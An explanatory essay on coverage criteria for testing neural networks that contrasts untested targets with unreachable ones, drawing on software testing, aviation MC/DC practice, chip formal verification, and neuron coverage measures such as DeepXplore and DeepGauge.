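# Coverage criteria for testing neural networks, and the difference between untested and unreachable

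## What a coverage criterion measures, and why neural networks need their own

Coverage criteria are rules for measuring how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a system. Each criterion lists things to exercise, such as the lines of a program, and coverage is the share of that list the tests reach. Software engineers have studied such measures since the 1970s, and researchers began designing them for neural networks in 2017. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject and describes two uses. Teams can use coverage to estimate how much of a model's behaviour their tests have exercised, and tools can search automatically for inputs that increase coverage, on the assumption that wider exploration finds more errors.

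Testing cannot guarantee that a program is free of errors, so testers use coverage as an approximate substitute. Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A few years later, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart looked for a criterion strong enough that any program passing an adequate set of tests would have to be free of errors. According to *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, other researchers soon ruled this out because no computable criterion has the necessary properties.

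A coverage figure below 100% doesn't show whether the tests missed the remaining items on the criterion's list or whether no test could hit them. More testing helps only in the first case.

### Suites, oracles and targets

A *test suite* is the finite set of inputs that a tester runs against the system. Testing also requires judging the outputs, so Pezzè and Young (2007) define a test case as a set of inputs, execution conditions and a pass/fail criterion. A *test oracle* is the means of judging whether an output is correct.

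For a payroll program, the oracle may be a table of correct answers. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) explains that learned systems often have no such oracle, so people have to label the test data by hand, which is expensive. One alternative is to run several systems built for the same job on the same input and treat disagreement as a sign of error, but this fails when the systems share a mistake. Another is to change an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then check that the system's output changes accordingly.

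Coverage does not measure correctness. Zhu and colleagues point out that, under the usual definitions, a test suite's adequacy does not depend on whether the outputs were right. A suite can exercise every item the criterion lists while every output is wrong, and without an oracle to check the outputs, nobody will notice.

In the standard definition, by the textbook authors Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt, a coverage criterion is "a rule or collection of rules that impose specific test requirements ..." (quoted in Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*). Each requirement is a *coverage target*, a single item that some test has to exercise. The rules must be complete and unambiguous, so that two people who apply them to the same system get the same list of targets.

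Johnson's lecture slides *Criteria-based Test Design*, adapted from Ammann and Offutt's, illustrate the definition with jelly beans. A bag holds six flavours in four colours: lemon and apricot are yellow, cantaloupe and tangerine are orange, pistachio is green and pear is white. A taster tries lemon, pistachio, pear and tangerine. This covers four of the six targets, or 67%, under the criterion "taste every flavour", and all four targets, or 100%, under "taste every colour". Readers therefore need to know which list of targets a coverage figure refers to before they can interpret it.

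For programs, the simplest list contains every statement. Branch coverage is stricter because its targets are the transfers of control. If a program skips a step when some condition is false, a suite can execute every statement without ever testing the skip. Path coverage goes further and lists every complete route through the program. A program with a loop can have infinitely many routes, so no finite suite can cover them all. These are all forms of *structural coverage*, whose targets come from a system's internal structure. A tester can instead draw up the list from the specification, with one target for each behaviour the system is supposed to have.

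### Properties that a criterion should have

The coverage of a suite is the number of targets on the list that at least one test hits, divided by the total number of targets. Adding tests never lowers coverage, because a target stays hit once any test has hit it. The order of the tests does not matter. Coverage also has a known maximum, 100%, which gives testers a point at which to stop. Zhu and colleagues report similar axioms that Zhu and Hall proposed in 1993: the empty suite scores 0, a suite of all possible inputs scores 1, and a suite never scores less than any suite it contains.

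A coverage measure that isn't based on a list of things to cover can easily lose basic properties, such as never falling when tests are added. Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, measures how widely neurons' outputs spread over the test suite. Kim and colleagues object to it with an example. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 at one neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes the original tests.

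Yuan and colleagues' remedy was to update the score only when a new test raises it, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the ±5 tests come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. If the ±10 tests come first, it stays at 100, because the ±5 tests would lower it and are ignored. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that reordering the same tests could lower the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no upper limit, so it cannot show when testing is complete. Kim and colleagues accept that such a score could still help a tool that searches for new inputs, but they seem plainly right to object that a developer cannot read it as a share of anything.

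The axiom that a suite of all possible inputs scores 1 holds only if every target can be hit by some input. Programs routinely violate this condition. Zhu and colleagues give the example of dead code, statements that no input can cause to run, and Kim and colleagues note that full coverage is for this reason often impractical even in conventional software. The maximum is therefore always 100%, but it may be impossible for any suite to reach.

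Reaching full coverage does not prove much. Pezzè and Young compare coverage criteria to building codes. A buyer might well reject a house that is not up to code, but would not buy one just because it is. Similarly, low coverage is a warning, at least where a test could have hit the missing targets.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network computes its output through many small units called *neurons*. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's *activation*. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with 0. A ReLU neuron is *on* when its activation is above 0 and *off* when it is 0. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of one layer are the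 inputs to the next.

Programmers choose a network's number of layers and neurons, but a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. Whatever rules the network has learned are in these weights. Every connection between neurons has a weight, so real networks have a great many of them. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested fifteen networks with between 52 and 94,059 neurons each.

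A network with five neurons is enough to show the problem. Its input x is a number between 0 and 1. Four neurons, h1 to h4, form the first layer, and a single neuron g forms the second. The output is y, and the specification is that y must never exceed 1. The weights are set by hand for the purpose of illustration. Written as a program, the whole network is this:

```
def relu(z):
    if z > 0:
        return z
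    else:
        return 0

def network(x):
    h1 = relu(x)
    h2 = relu(x - 0.5)
    h3 = relu(x - 0.999)
    h4 = relu(x - 2)
    g  = relu(h2 - h1)
    return h1 + 100*h3 + h4 + g
```

For most inputs the output is approximately x and the specification holds, but it fails near the top of the range. At x = 1 the activations are h1 = 1, h2 = 0.5 and h3 = 0.001, while h4 and g are 0. The weight of 100 scales h3 to 0.1, so y is 1.1. The violation begins when x + 100(x − 0.999) exceeds 1, at x = 100.9/101, or about 0.99901. The faulty inputs make up roughly a thousandth of the range.

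### Why code coverage says little

When the program runs on the single input x = 0.2, the first call to `relu` receives 0.2 and takes the upper branch, and the second receives −0.3 and takes the lower one. This one test therefore achieves 100% statement coverage and 100% branch coverage, which completes the structural testing by the standards of ordinary software. But the output, 0.2, is correct, so the test does not reveal the fault.

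The fault is in the number 100. Changing it to 0 lowers the output at x = 1 from 1.1 to 1 but leaves the program's lines and branches the same, so a list of them cannot distinguish the faulty network from the repaired one.

Pei and colleagues compare neural networks with a conventional program that misbehaves only when its input is 0xdeadbeef. A random tester would almost never draw that value, but a branch coverage report would show a branch that no test had taken, and a tester could then read its condition and construct the input. In the five-neuron network, the corresponding condition, "x is above 0.999", has no branch and exists only as the constant inside h3.

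Real networks behave similarly. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that a basic network is a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by an operation on every element of the result. The software that carries out these operations may contain plenty of branches, but many depend on the sizes of the matrices, which the architecture fixes. Different inputs will therefore often run the same lines and take the same branches, yet produce interestingly different outputs.

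Pei and colleagues compared line coverage with neuron coverage in fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks (recognising handwritten digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDF files and malicious Android apps). They ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each network. Line coverage of the Python code was 100% for all fifteen. Neuron coverage, which they defined as the share of neurons whose rescaled activation rose above 0.75 for at least one of the ten inputs, ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%.

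DeepXplore concluded that neuron coverage is a far better measure than code coverage of how comprehensive the tests are. Its experiment shows only that code coverage is close to useless for telling a careless test suite from a careful one, because ten arbitrary inputs were enough to maximize it. Neuron coverage still had room to rise, but whether suites with more of it find more faults is a separate empirical question.

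Still, the negative result explains why researchers looked for other lists. Candidates since 2017 include the activations of single neurons, relations between neurons, regions of the input space and behaviours named in a specification.

### Untested, unreachable and undecided

In the example, each of the five neurons is a target that at least one test must turn on, and the test suite consists of the inputs 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9.

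| x | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | g | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

All three outputs satisfy the specification. The suite has turned on h1 and h2, two of the five targets, so coverage is 40%. A tester who has only these results can't tell h3, h4 and g apart, because each is zero in every test.

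A target is *untested* when the suite has not exercised it. This is a fact about the suite that the tester can read off the table, and a different suite might exercise the target. Inputs can also be untested. Here, 0.7 is untested, as is nearly every other number between 0 and 1.

A target is *unreachable* when no input in the declared domain can exercise it. The *declared domain* is the set of inputs that a claim covers, in this case the numbers from 0 to 1. Whether a target is unreachable depends on the system and the domain, not on the test suite. Widening the domain can make an unreachable target reachable. For example, an input of 3 would turn h4 on, but 3 is outside the declared domain, so it does not count as a hit, and h4 may still be unreachable.

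One input that hits a target is enough to show that it is reachable, but showing that it is unreachable takes an argument that covers every input in the domain. Failed attempts to hit the target, however many, don't show this unless the tests have exhausted the domain. For example, a thousand inputs spread evenly from 0 to 0.99 would leave the h3 column full of zeros.

A target is *undecided* when no test has hit it and nobody has proved it unreachable. The term describes the state of the evidence and is different from *undecidable*, which in the theory of computation describes a class of questions that no single algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Whether a statement in a program is dead code is undecidable in this sense, as Zhu and colleagues note, though the answer is easy to find for many particular programs. From the table alone, h3, h4 and g are all undecided.

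The meaning of the 40% depends on whether the three missed targets are reachable. If all three are unreachable, the suite has already hit every target that any suite could hit, and its coverage should be two of two, but if all three are reachable, more than half the work remains. In the slides, Johnson asks students what it means when tests do not reach 100% coverage, but doesn't give an answer. Zhu and colleagues describe the natural fix, which is to count only the targets that some input can reach, and note that the tester must then find out which targets those are.

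The uncertainty can be large. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments, published by Elaine Weyuker in 1993, on a criterion whose targets are the paths from where a program sets a variable to where it uses the value. In two groups of programs, an average of 49% and 56% of these paths were infeasible, so even a suite that covered every feasible path would have scored only about half. Chip designers also have to tell untested targets from unreachable ones, and they can often do so by formally proving that a target is unreachable.

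## How software and hardware verification separate missed targets from impossible ones

Aviation software teams sort missed targets mainly by review, comparing each piece of unexecuted code with the requirements. Chip designers can automate much of this sorting.

### Three criteria on one function

This function chooses an action for a boiler from its temperature and pressure:

```
def control(temp, pressure):
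    action = "run"
    if temp > 90 or pressure > 8:
        action = "warn"
    if temp > 100 and action == "run":
        action = "shut down"
    return action
```

Statement coverage requires the tests to run all six statements. A single test with a temperature of 95 and a pressure of 5 runs all of them except the shutdown.

Branch coverage requires each `if` to be true in at least one test and false in at least one, so the two `if`s give four targets. Aviation standards use the closely related decision coverage, which has the same targets for this function. The test at 95 degrees makes the first `if` true and the second false. Another test, with a temperature of 20 and a pressure of 5, makes the first `if` false, which brings the total to three of the four targets.

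Both tests would give the same results if the programmer had forgotten to write `or pressure > 8`, because the pressure is low in both. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, addresses this weakness. A *decision* is the whole expression after `if`, and a *condition* is one of its true-or-false parts. MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. For a decision of the form "A or B", three tests are enough, as Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*:

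| temp | pressure | temp > 90 | pressure > 8 | first decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | true | false | true |
| 20 | 5 | false | false | false |
| 20 | 9 | false | true | true |

The top two rows differ only in the temperature condition, and the decision changes with it. The bottom two rows differ only in the pressure condition, and the decision changes again. A decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination would take 2ⁿ. For ten inputs, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

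None of these tests runs the shutdown, because the shutdown statement and the branch leading to it are unreachable. The second `if` is true only when the temperature is above 100 and the action is still "run", but the first `if` has already changed the action to "warn" for any temperature above 90. The second decision is therefore always false, and neither of its conditions can change its outcome. The best possible test suite scores five of six statements (83%), three of four branches (75%) and two of four conditions (50%).

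Sometimes the criterion itself creates an impossible target. In its original form, MC/DC requires the tester to change one condition while holding all the others fixed. The decision "(A and B) or (A and C)" contains A twice, and aviation practice counts each occurrence as a separate condition, but nobody can change one occurrence without the other. The current aviation standard, DO-178C, officially permits a variant called masking MC/DC that can handle some decisions of this kind, according to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012). Under this variant, other conditions may change too, provided that they cannot affect the result. If B is true and C is false, for example, "A and C" is false whatever A is, so any change in the result must come from the first A. (Researchers have since adapted MC/DC to neurons.)

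### Why no tool can find every infeasible target

The contradiction in `control` is easy to find by hand, but the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can find every infeasible target in every program. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any given program that needs no input finishes or runs forever, because a statement added at the end is reachable exactly when the rest of the program finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work rules this out.

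It can be very hard to tell whether even a single condition can ever be true. Suppose a program takes a branch only if xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number above 2. The branch is unreachable, but showing this means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Before Andrew Wiles published his proof in 1995, a tester would have had to list the branch as undecided.

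A tool that always finishes and never gives a wrong answer must therefore leave some targets undecided. But the theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. A machine with fixed memory has finitely many states, so a tool could in principle go through them all, and chip verification takes advantage of this.

### How aviation teams resolve a gap

DO-178C and its predecessor, DO-178B, set out what developers of aircraft software should do to get regulators' approval. The required coverage depends on a safety assessment of the system. As Hayhurst and colleagues describe DO-178B, software at levels A to C needs statement coverage, levels A and B also need decision coverage, and only level A, the most demanding, needs MC/DC.

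The team writes its tests from the requirements and then measures how much of the code the tests ran. If the tests miss a line, the team isn't supposed to read the code and invent an input that runs it. Someone who writes tests that way tends to take the code's output as the expected answer, and won't notice a requirement that nobody implemented. If the boiler's requirements call for a shutdown above 100 degrees, a tester working from them will try 105, get "warn" instead of a shutdown, and discover the fault.

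*SWE-189*, a page in NASA's software engineering handbook, lists four explanations for code that no test ran. Rapita Systems, which sells coverage tools, gives the same list with remedies, and DO-178C adds detail on deliberately inactive code.

| Explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Missing test: a requirement covers the code, but nobody wrote a test for it | Write the test |
| Missing requirement: the code does something essential that no requirement mentions | Add the requirement and its tests |
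| Dead code: no requirement calls for the code and the software does not need it | Remove the code |
| Deactivated code: the developers keep the code but do not intend it to run in the current configuration | Document it and prevent accidental activation |

For example, if one program serves two aircraft models, the functions that only one model uses are deactivated code on the other. DO-178C requires developers to identify such code during planning, trace it to requirements and include a mechanism that prevents it from running by accident. They must also develop it like the rest of the code, though *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* notes that the standard allows lighter verification of code that no configuration will run.

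Rapita Systems recommends removing dead code, while NASA accepts leaving it untested if engineers document their reasons and assess the risk. DO-178B's definition of dead code, which Security Reviewer quotes, is narrower than the one in the table. It covers only code that cannot run in an operational configuration because of a design error and that traces to no requirement.

This classification therefore differs somewhat from the division into reachable and unreachable code. A missing test or requirement usually means the code is reachable but untested. Deactivated code is unreachable in one configuration but may be reachable in another, so its status depends on the declared domain. Engineers also have to judge which explanation applies, and a mistake could remove reachable code from the list of things to test.

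Investigating a coverage gap can expose an error even when every test has passed. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement to compute "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The programmer mistypes A as B, so the code computes "B and (B xor C)". Four tests written from the requirement all produce the right output, but the MC/DC analysis shows that they don't demonstrate the effect of the "xor" when B is false. No input can demonstrate it, because the mistyped code always outputs false when B is false. An engineer who returns to the requirement to write the missing test should notice the typing error.

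### How chip designers prove targets unreachable

Chip designers describe a circuit in code and simulate it before manufacturing it. The circuit stores its state as bits in *registers*, and the state can change at each tick of a clock. Sorting through the targets that simulation misses can take longer than writing new tests. Mentor Graphics, which sells verification tools, cites a customer's 2011 paper on a single design in its tutorial *Expediting the Code Coverage Closure Using Static Formal Techniques* (2015). Deciding which targets to waive took 270 person-weeks, and writing missing tests took 180.

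The tutorial recommends a procedure that automates much of this sorting:

1. Engineers simulate the design with many input sequences and store the coverage results in a database.
2. They collect the targets that no simulation hit. These include lines, branches and conditions, as in software. There are also *toggle* targets, which require a bit to change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and state-machine targets, which are the states of a controller and the transitions between them.
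3. They give these targets and the design to a formal tool, which looks for a way to hit each target or a proof that there is none.
4. The tool writes the targets it has proved unreachable to an exclusion file, and the engineers recalculate coverage without them.

The formal tool analyzes all permitted input sequences at once. In outline, it starts from the circuit's state after a reset and works out every state the circuit could enter after one clock tick, then after two, and so on. If it finds a way to hit the target, it returns a *reaching trace*, a sequence of inputs that hits the target, which engineers can turn into a test. If another tick adds no new states, the tool has found every state the circuit can enter. A target is unreachable if the circuit cannot hit it in any of these states under any permitted input.

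A circuit with n bits of registers has at most 2ⁿ states, so this search must end eventually. But 2ⁿ is enormous for a real chip, and even tools that represent whole sets of states with formulas run out of time or memory on some targets. The tool may then be able to show only that no input sequence hits the target within a certain number of ticks. In *On Verification Coverage Metrics in Formal Verification and Speeding Verification Closure*, Ranjan, Weber and Hanna of the tool vendor Jasper Design Automation divide targets into reachable, unreachable and unresolved. This report calls the unresolved ones undecided.

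Some proofs that code is unreachable are simple. In one of Mentor Graphics' examples, a piece of code sets a two-bit value R to 00, 01 or 11. A later piece has a separate case for each of the four possible two-bit values, so the case for 10 can never run.

### What exclusion does to the percentage

Mentor Graphics shows the coverage of one file, part of a controller for the PCI connection standard, before and after exclusion:

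| Target type | Before exclusion | After exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 93 of 98 (95%) | 93 of 93 (100%) |
| State-machine transitions | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Branches | 21 of 22 (95%) | 21 of 22 (95%) |
| Toggles | 100 of 106 (94%) | 100 of 106 (94%) |

The tests ran the same number of statements, but the denominator fell from 98 to 93. The one missing branch and six missing toggles stayed in the count, so engineers still had to deal with them.

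A larger example in the tutorial comes from the memory manufacturer Micron. Of 2,258 targets, the tool found 1,860 reachable and 347 unreachable, and left 51 undecided. Without exclusions, no test suite could have scored above 84.6%, although Micron's rules required 100% code coverage before sign-off. Excluding the 347 unreachable targets leaves 1,911, so a suite that hit all 1,860 targets known to be reachable would score 97.3%. Excluding the 51 undecided targets as well would raise the score to 100%, but without proof that those targets were unreachable.

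Microsoft engineers independently checked one set of exclusions by extracting the relevant code and running all of its roughly 64,000 possible cases. None hit the excluded target. Testing alone could show that the target was unreachable in that code because there were few enough cases to run them all.

### When a proof of unreachability misleads

A proof of unreachability holds only for the inputs the tool analyzed. Circuits receive inputs that follow rules, such as a communication protocol, so engineers give the tool *constraints* that rule out illegal sequences. If a constraint also rules out legal sequences, the tool may correctly prove that no permitted input hits a target that the finished chip will hit in use. Ranjan and colleagues call this over-constraining and warn that it creates false confidence, since the design might fail in the states that the constraints exclude.

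Configuration settings can have the same effect. In another of Mentor Graphics' examples, a condition depends on the signal `use_conf`, and one combination of values becomes unreachable if the design ties that signal permanently to 0. Excluding the combination is right if the product itself fixes the signal at 0. If an engineer fixes it only to simplify the analysis, customers may later use a mode that nobody has tested.

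Constraints that are too loose cause a less dangerous error than constraints that are too tight. Engineers at Rockwell Automation asked a formal tool to prove that two combinations of conditions their tests had not hit could not occur. The tool returned a counterexample, but its inputs violated the protocol. An engineer can inspect the trace of such a counterexample and see that it is illegal. When a proof depends on an overly tight constraint, there is no trace to inspect, and excluding the target then removes it from the coverage report.

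Ranjan and colleagues suggest starting with no constraints and adding them in stages. Any target that is unreachable without constraints will stay unreachable with them, because constraints only remove inputs. If a target first becomes unreachable after engineers add a particular constraint, they know which assumption to check.

A target that is proven unreachable can be evidence of a mistake in the design. No input can reach the boiler function's shutdown, so a formal tool could correctly exclude it from the coverage count. Coverage would then rise to 100% of statements, branches and conditions, but the boiler would still never shut down. In *How to Avoid the Pitfalls of Mixing Formal and Simulation Coverage*, the Siemens engineers Eslinger, Hupcey and Tusinschi also treat dead code as a sign of a bug. Someone therefore needs to ask why a target is unreachable before excluding it. At the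 chip company Microsemi, the design team reviewed the tool's exclusion list before approving it.

### Two hundred million targets

Such reviews become difficult on large chips. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, describes a talk by Qualcomm engineer Luv Sampat at an event for users of Synopsys's formal tools. Sampat said that one of the larger configurations of Qualcomm's signal-processor cores had more than 200 million coverage goals. A formal tool might mark millions of these unreachable, and any of those results might come from an overly tight constraint or an unsupported use of the design. Only a designer can tell, and designers can't check millions of results. In practice, engineers write blanket exceptions, which weaken the analysis and may not carry over to the next version of the design.

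Qualcomm worked with Synopsys on a method that splits the analysis into smaller tasks, each containing only the logic that can affect its targets. In a test with more than 50 million targets, the number left uncovered fell from 2.4 million to 900,000, and toggle coverage rose from 70% to 93%. Qualcomm's engineers had rejected the standard approach's results as too noisy but were willing to use the new ones.

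*Reducing Manual Effort and Achieving Better Chip Verification Coverage with AI* (Reddy, 2024), a Synopsys blog post, describes NVIDIA designs with more than 100 million targets. Many blocks appear several times on the same chip with different inputs fixed in each copy, so each copy needs its own list of exclusions. Reddy reports that unreachability analysis raised NVIDIA's coverage metrics by 10–20%.

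These figures come from vendors, or from customers presenting at vendors' events, and none comes from an independent comparison. Excluding targets also raises the coverage percentage even when the chip receives no more testing. The more useful result is that engineers can spend their time on the remaining targets.

The procedure works because a digital circuit has finitely many states, so a search for new ones must end. The targets are also discrete, because a line either runs or does not, and a bit either changes or stays the same. Finally, engineers write down which inputs they permit, in a form that a tool can apply and a reviewer can challenge. A neuron also either turns on or does not, and a tool can prove that some neurons never turn on, but it is much harder to write a constraint that admits every photograph of a road and nothing else.

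## Coverage of single neurons

The simplest coverage criterion for a neural network has one target per neuron, which a test hits by activating it. Pei and colleagues introduced this measure, *neuron coverage*, in 2017 along with DeepXplore, a tool that searches for inputs on which similar networks disagree. Let N be the set of neurons, T the test suite and out(n, x) the activation of neuron n on input x. For a chosen threshold t, the suite's coverage is

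NCov(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of items in". (The formula in the DeepXplore paper actually requires a neuron to exceed the threshold on every test, but in the experiments one test is enough.)

With a threshold of 0, a ReLU neuron counts as covered once any test turns it on. Here are three tests on the five-neuron network, whose input lies between 0 and 1 and whose output y must never exceed 1:

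| x | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | g | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.999005 | 0.999005 | 0.499005 | 0.000005 | 0 | 0 | 0.999505 |

The first two tests turn on h1 and h2, so they cover two of five neurons, or 40%. The third also turns on h3, which brings coverage to 60%. No other test in the domain can raise it, because h4 turns on only for inputs above 2, which are outside the domain, and g turns on only when h2 exceeds h1, which never happens. The suite therefore has the highest possible coverage, but all three outputs satisfy the specification, so it misses the fault, which begins at about 0.99901.

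### The choice of threshold

Raising the threshold makes the targets harder to cover and can make some of them unreachable. If t is 0.75, h1 is the only neuron in the example that any input can cover, since h2 never exceeds 0.5 in the domain and h3 never exceeds 0.001. The same three tests now score 20%, which is again the maximum.

Some layers produce much larger numbers than others, so a threshold of 0.75 could be easy to exceed in one layer and impossible to reach in another. Pei and colleagues therefore rescaled the activations in such networks so that every layer ran from 0 to 1. For each input, they subtracted the layer's smallest activation and divided by the difference between its largest and smallest.

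In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) object that the rescaled activations are not comparable between inputs. In the five-neuron network, h1 always has the largest activation in its layer, so rescaling turns that activation into 1 whether x is 0.01 or 1. They also found that typical activations differ greatly between neurons in the same network. If all neurons share a single threshold, a neuron whose activations are always small will never reach it.

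Pei and colleagues justify counting neurons by arguing that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input. They tested this on LeNet-5, a network of 268 neurons that recognizes handwritten digits. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits. So the set of active neurons carries information about what the network is recognizing, but this doesn't show that each neuron stands for a separate rule that needs its own test.

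### How DeepXplore searches for tests

DeepXplore needs two or more networks that do the same job. It starts from a *seed*, an unlabelled input that all the networks assign to the same class c, and changes it in small steps:

1. The tool picks one network, j, at random. It will try to make this network disagree with the others.
2. It picks a neuron n that no test has activated yet, and scores the current input x with the formula below.
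3. It calculates the *gradient* of the score, which gives the effect of a small change in each part of the input, such as each pixel. It then moves the input slightly in the direction that raises the score.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until network j disagrees with the others. It then saves the input as a test, updates its record of activated neurons and goes on to the next seed, until the suite reaches the desired coverage.

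The score is

(sum of F_k(x)[c] over the other networks k) − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x)

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence that x belongs to class c, and f_n(x) is the activation of neuron n. The score rises when network j's confidence in the original class falls while the other networks' confidence stays the same, or when neuron n becomes more active. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance these effects. Training also uses gradients, but to change the weights rather than the inputs.

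The user can restrict the changes to keep the inputs realistic. For images, Pei and colleagues let the tool brighten or darken the whole picture, or add small black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. To keep Android apps working, they let it only add entries to the manifest, the file that lists an app's components and permissions.

The coverage part of the score gives the search no direction when a ReLU neuron is off. At x = 0.7, for example, a small change in x leaves h3 at 0, so the gradient of h3 is 0. The search can turn h3 on only if the rest of the score happens to move x past 0.999.

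Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on fifteen networks with 2,000 seeds each and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. On average, the tool took less than a second on a laptop to generate an input that exposed an error. One driving network correctly steered left on an image but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version of it. On average, the generated tests covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of randomly chosen test inputs and 33.2% more than *adversarial inputs*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. Adding 100 generated inputs to the training data of three digit-recognition networks improved their accuracy by 1–3% more than adding random or adversarial ones did.

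The tool also reached 100% neuron coverage, in about seven seconds for the digit networks. But for the digit, photograph and driving networks, Pei and colleagues left out the fully connected layers because some neurons there were very hard to activate. In these layers, every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Nobody had proved the hard-to-activate neurons unreachable, so the 100% depends on leaving out neurons that might be reachable.

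It is also unclear how much the coverage part of the score contributed. Pei and colleagues ran the digit experiment three times with λ₂ = 1 and three times with λ₂ = 0, which switches that part off. Switching it on raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14%. It also moved the generated images 7–30% further from their seeds, which Pei and colleagues count as greater diversity. They argue that many of the extra disagreements in the runs without it had the same underlying cause. They may be right, but the distance between a test and its seed doesn't show how much the tests differ from one another. Later studies examined directly whether higher coverage goes with finding more faults.

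### Why neuron coverage fills up so quickly

Critics soon objected that neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy. Sun, Huang and colleagues write in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a few training inputs can bring it to 100%. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result by Sun and colleagues on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, in which 25 randomly chosen images activated nearly every neuron.

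In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon (2019) needed only two inputs to activate every neuron in LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons. After coverage reached 100%, the search still found many inputs that caused disagreements. A suite of two tests could therefore have the same coverage as a suite of hundreds.

Sekhon's experiment used a threshold of 0, and most inputs activated most of LeNet-1's neurons. If a neuron fires for a fraction p of inputs, the chance that m random inputs all leave it off is (1 − p)^m. In LeNet-5, an image activates about 31% of the neurons. A neuron that fires on 31% of images has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of staying off through 25 of them, while a neuron like h3, which fires on a thousandth of inputs, has about a 97.5% chance. Most of the score therefore comes from neurons that almost any test would activate, and the few that respond to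 rare inputs account for only the last few per cent.

Coverage grows more slowly with a higher threshold. With rescaled activations and a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7% of LeNet-1's neurons. The tester's choice of threshold can therefore make the same network design look fully tested after two inputs or little more than half tested after 10,000.

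### DeepGauge's finer measures

Ma and colleagues responded by requiring more than a single activation from each neuron. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron n, low(n) and high(n). This gives every neuron its own scale, so the neurons don't need a common threshold.

*k-multisection neuron coverage* divides the range from low(n) to high(n) into k equal sections, and each section is a target:

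KMNCov(T, k) = (number of sections hit, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Suppose the training inputs of the five-neuron network ran from 0 to 0.8. The activation of h1 then also ranged from 0 to 0.8, and with k = 4 its sections are 0–0.2, 0.2–0.4, 0.4–0.6 and 0.6–0.8. The tests 0.3 and 0.7 fall in the second and fourth sections, so coverage for h1 is 50%. Tests at 0.1 and 0.5 would complete it. (Sun and colleagues restate the measure more strictly, so that a neuron counts only when the tests have hit all its sections. By that rule h1 would score nothing yet.)

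The extra detail can expose a fault that neuron coverage misses. If the training inputs had run up to 1, h3 would have ranged from 0 to 0.001, and its second section would have begun at 0.00025. Only inputs of 0.99925 or more reach that section or the ones above it, and all of them produce an output above 1. But if the training inputs stopped at 0.8, h3 was always 0, so there is no range to divide.

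Two other measures look outside the training range. Let U be the number of neurons that some test pushes above high(n), and L the number that some test pushes below low(n). *Neuron boundary coverage* counts both kinds, and *strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the first:

NBCov(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

SNACov(T) = U / |N|

With training inputs from 0 to 0.8, the test input 0.999005 raises h1, h2 and h3 above their highest activations in training. Boundary coverage is three of ten targets, or 30%, and strong activation coverage is three of five, or 60%. No test suite within the domain can achieve higher coverage, because the five lower targets require activations below 0, which a ReLU cannot produce, and no input in the domain reaches the upper targets for h4 and g. If the training inputs had run up to 1, all ten targets would be unreachable, even though the network and its domain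 would be the same.

Every boundary target is by definition an activation that no training input produced, so the training data can't show that any input will hit it. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the 10,000 MNIST test images scored 13.5% for strong activation coverage and 9.1% for boundary coverage on LeNet-4, which has 148 neurons. The images therefore pushed 20 neurons above their training range and 7 below it. Ma and colleagues suggest that ReLU may explain why the lower targets are harder to hit. Any ReLU neuron that was off for at least one training input has a lower bound of 0, so its lower target is impossible. It is not known whether any input can hit the other missed targets.

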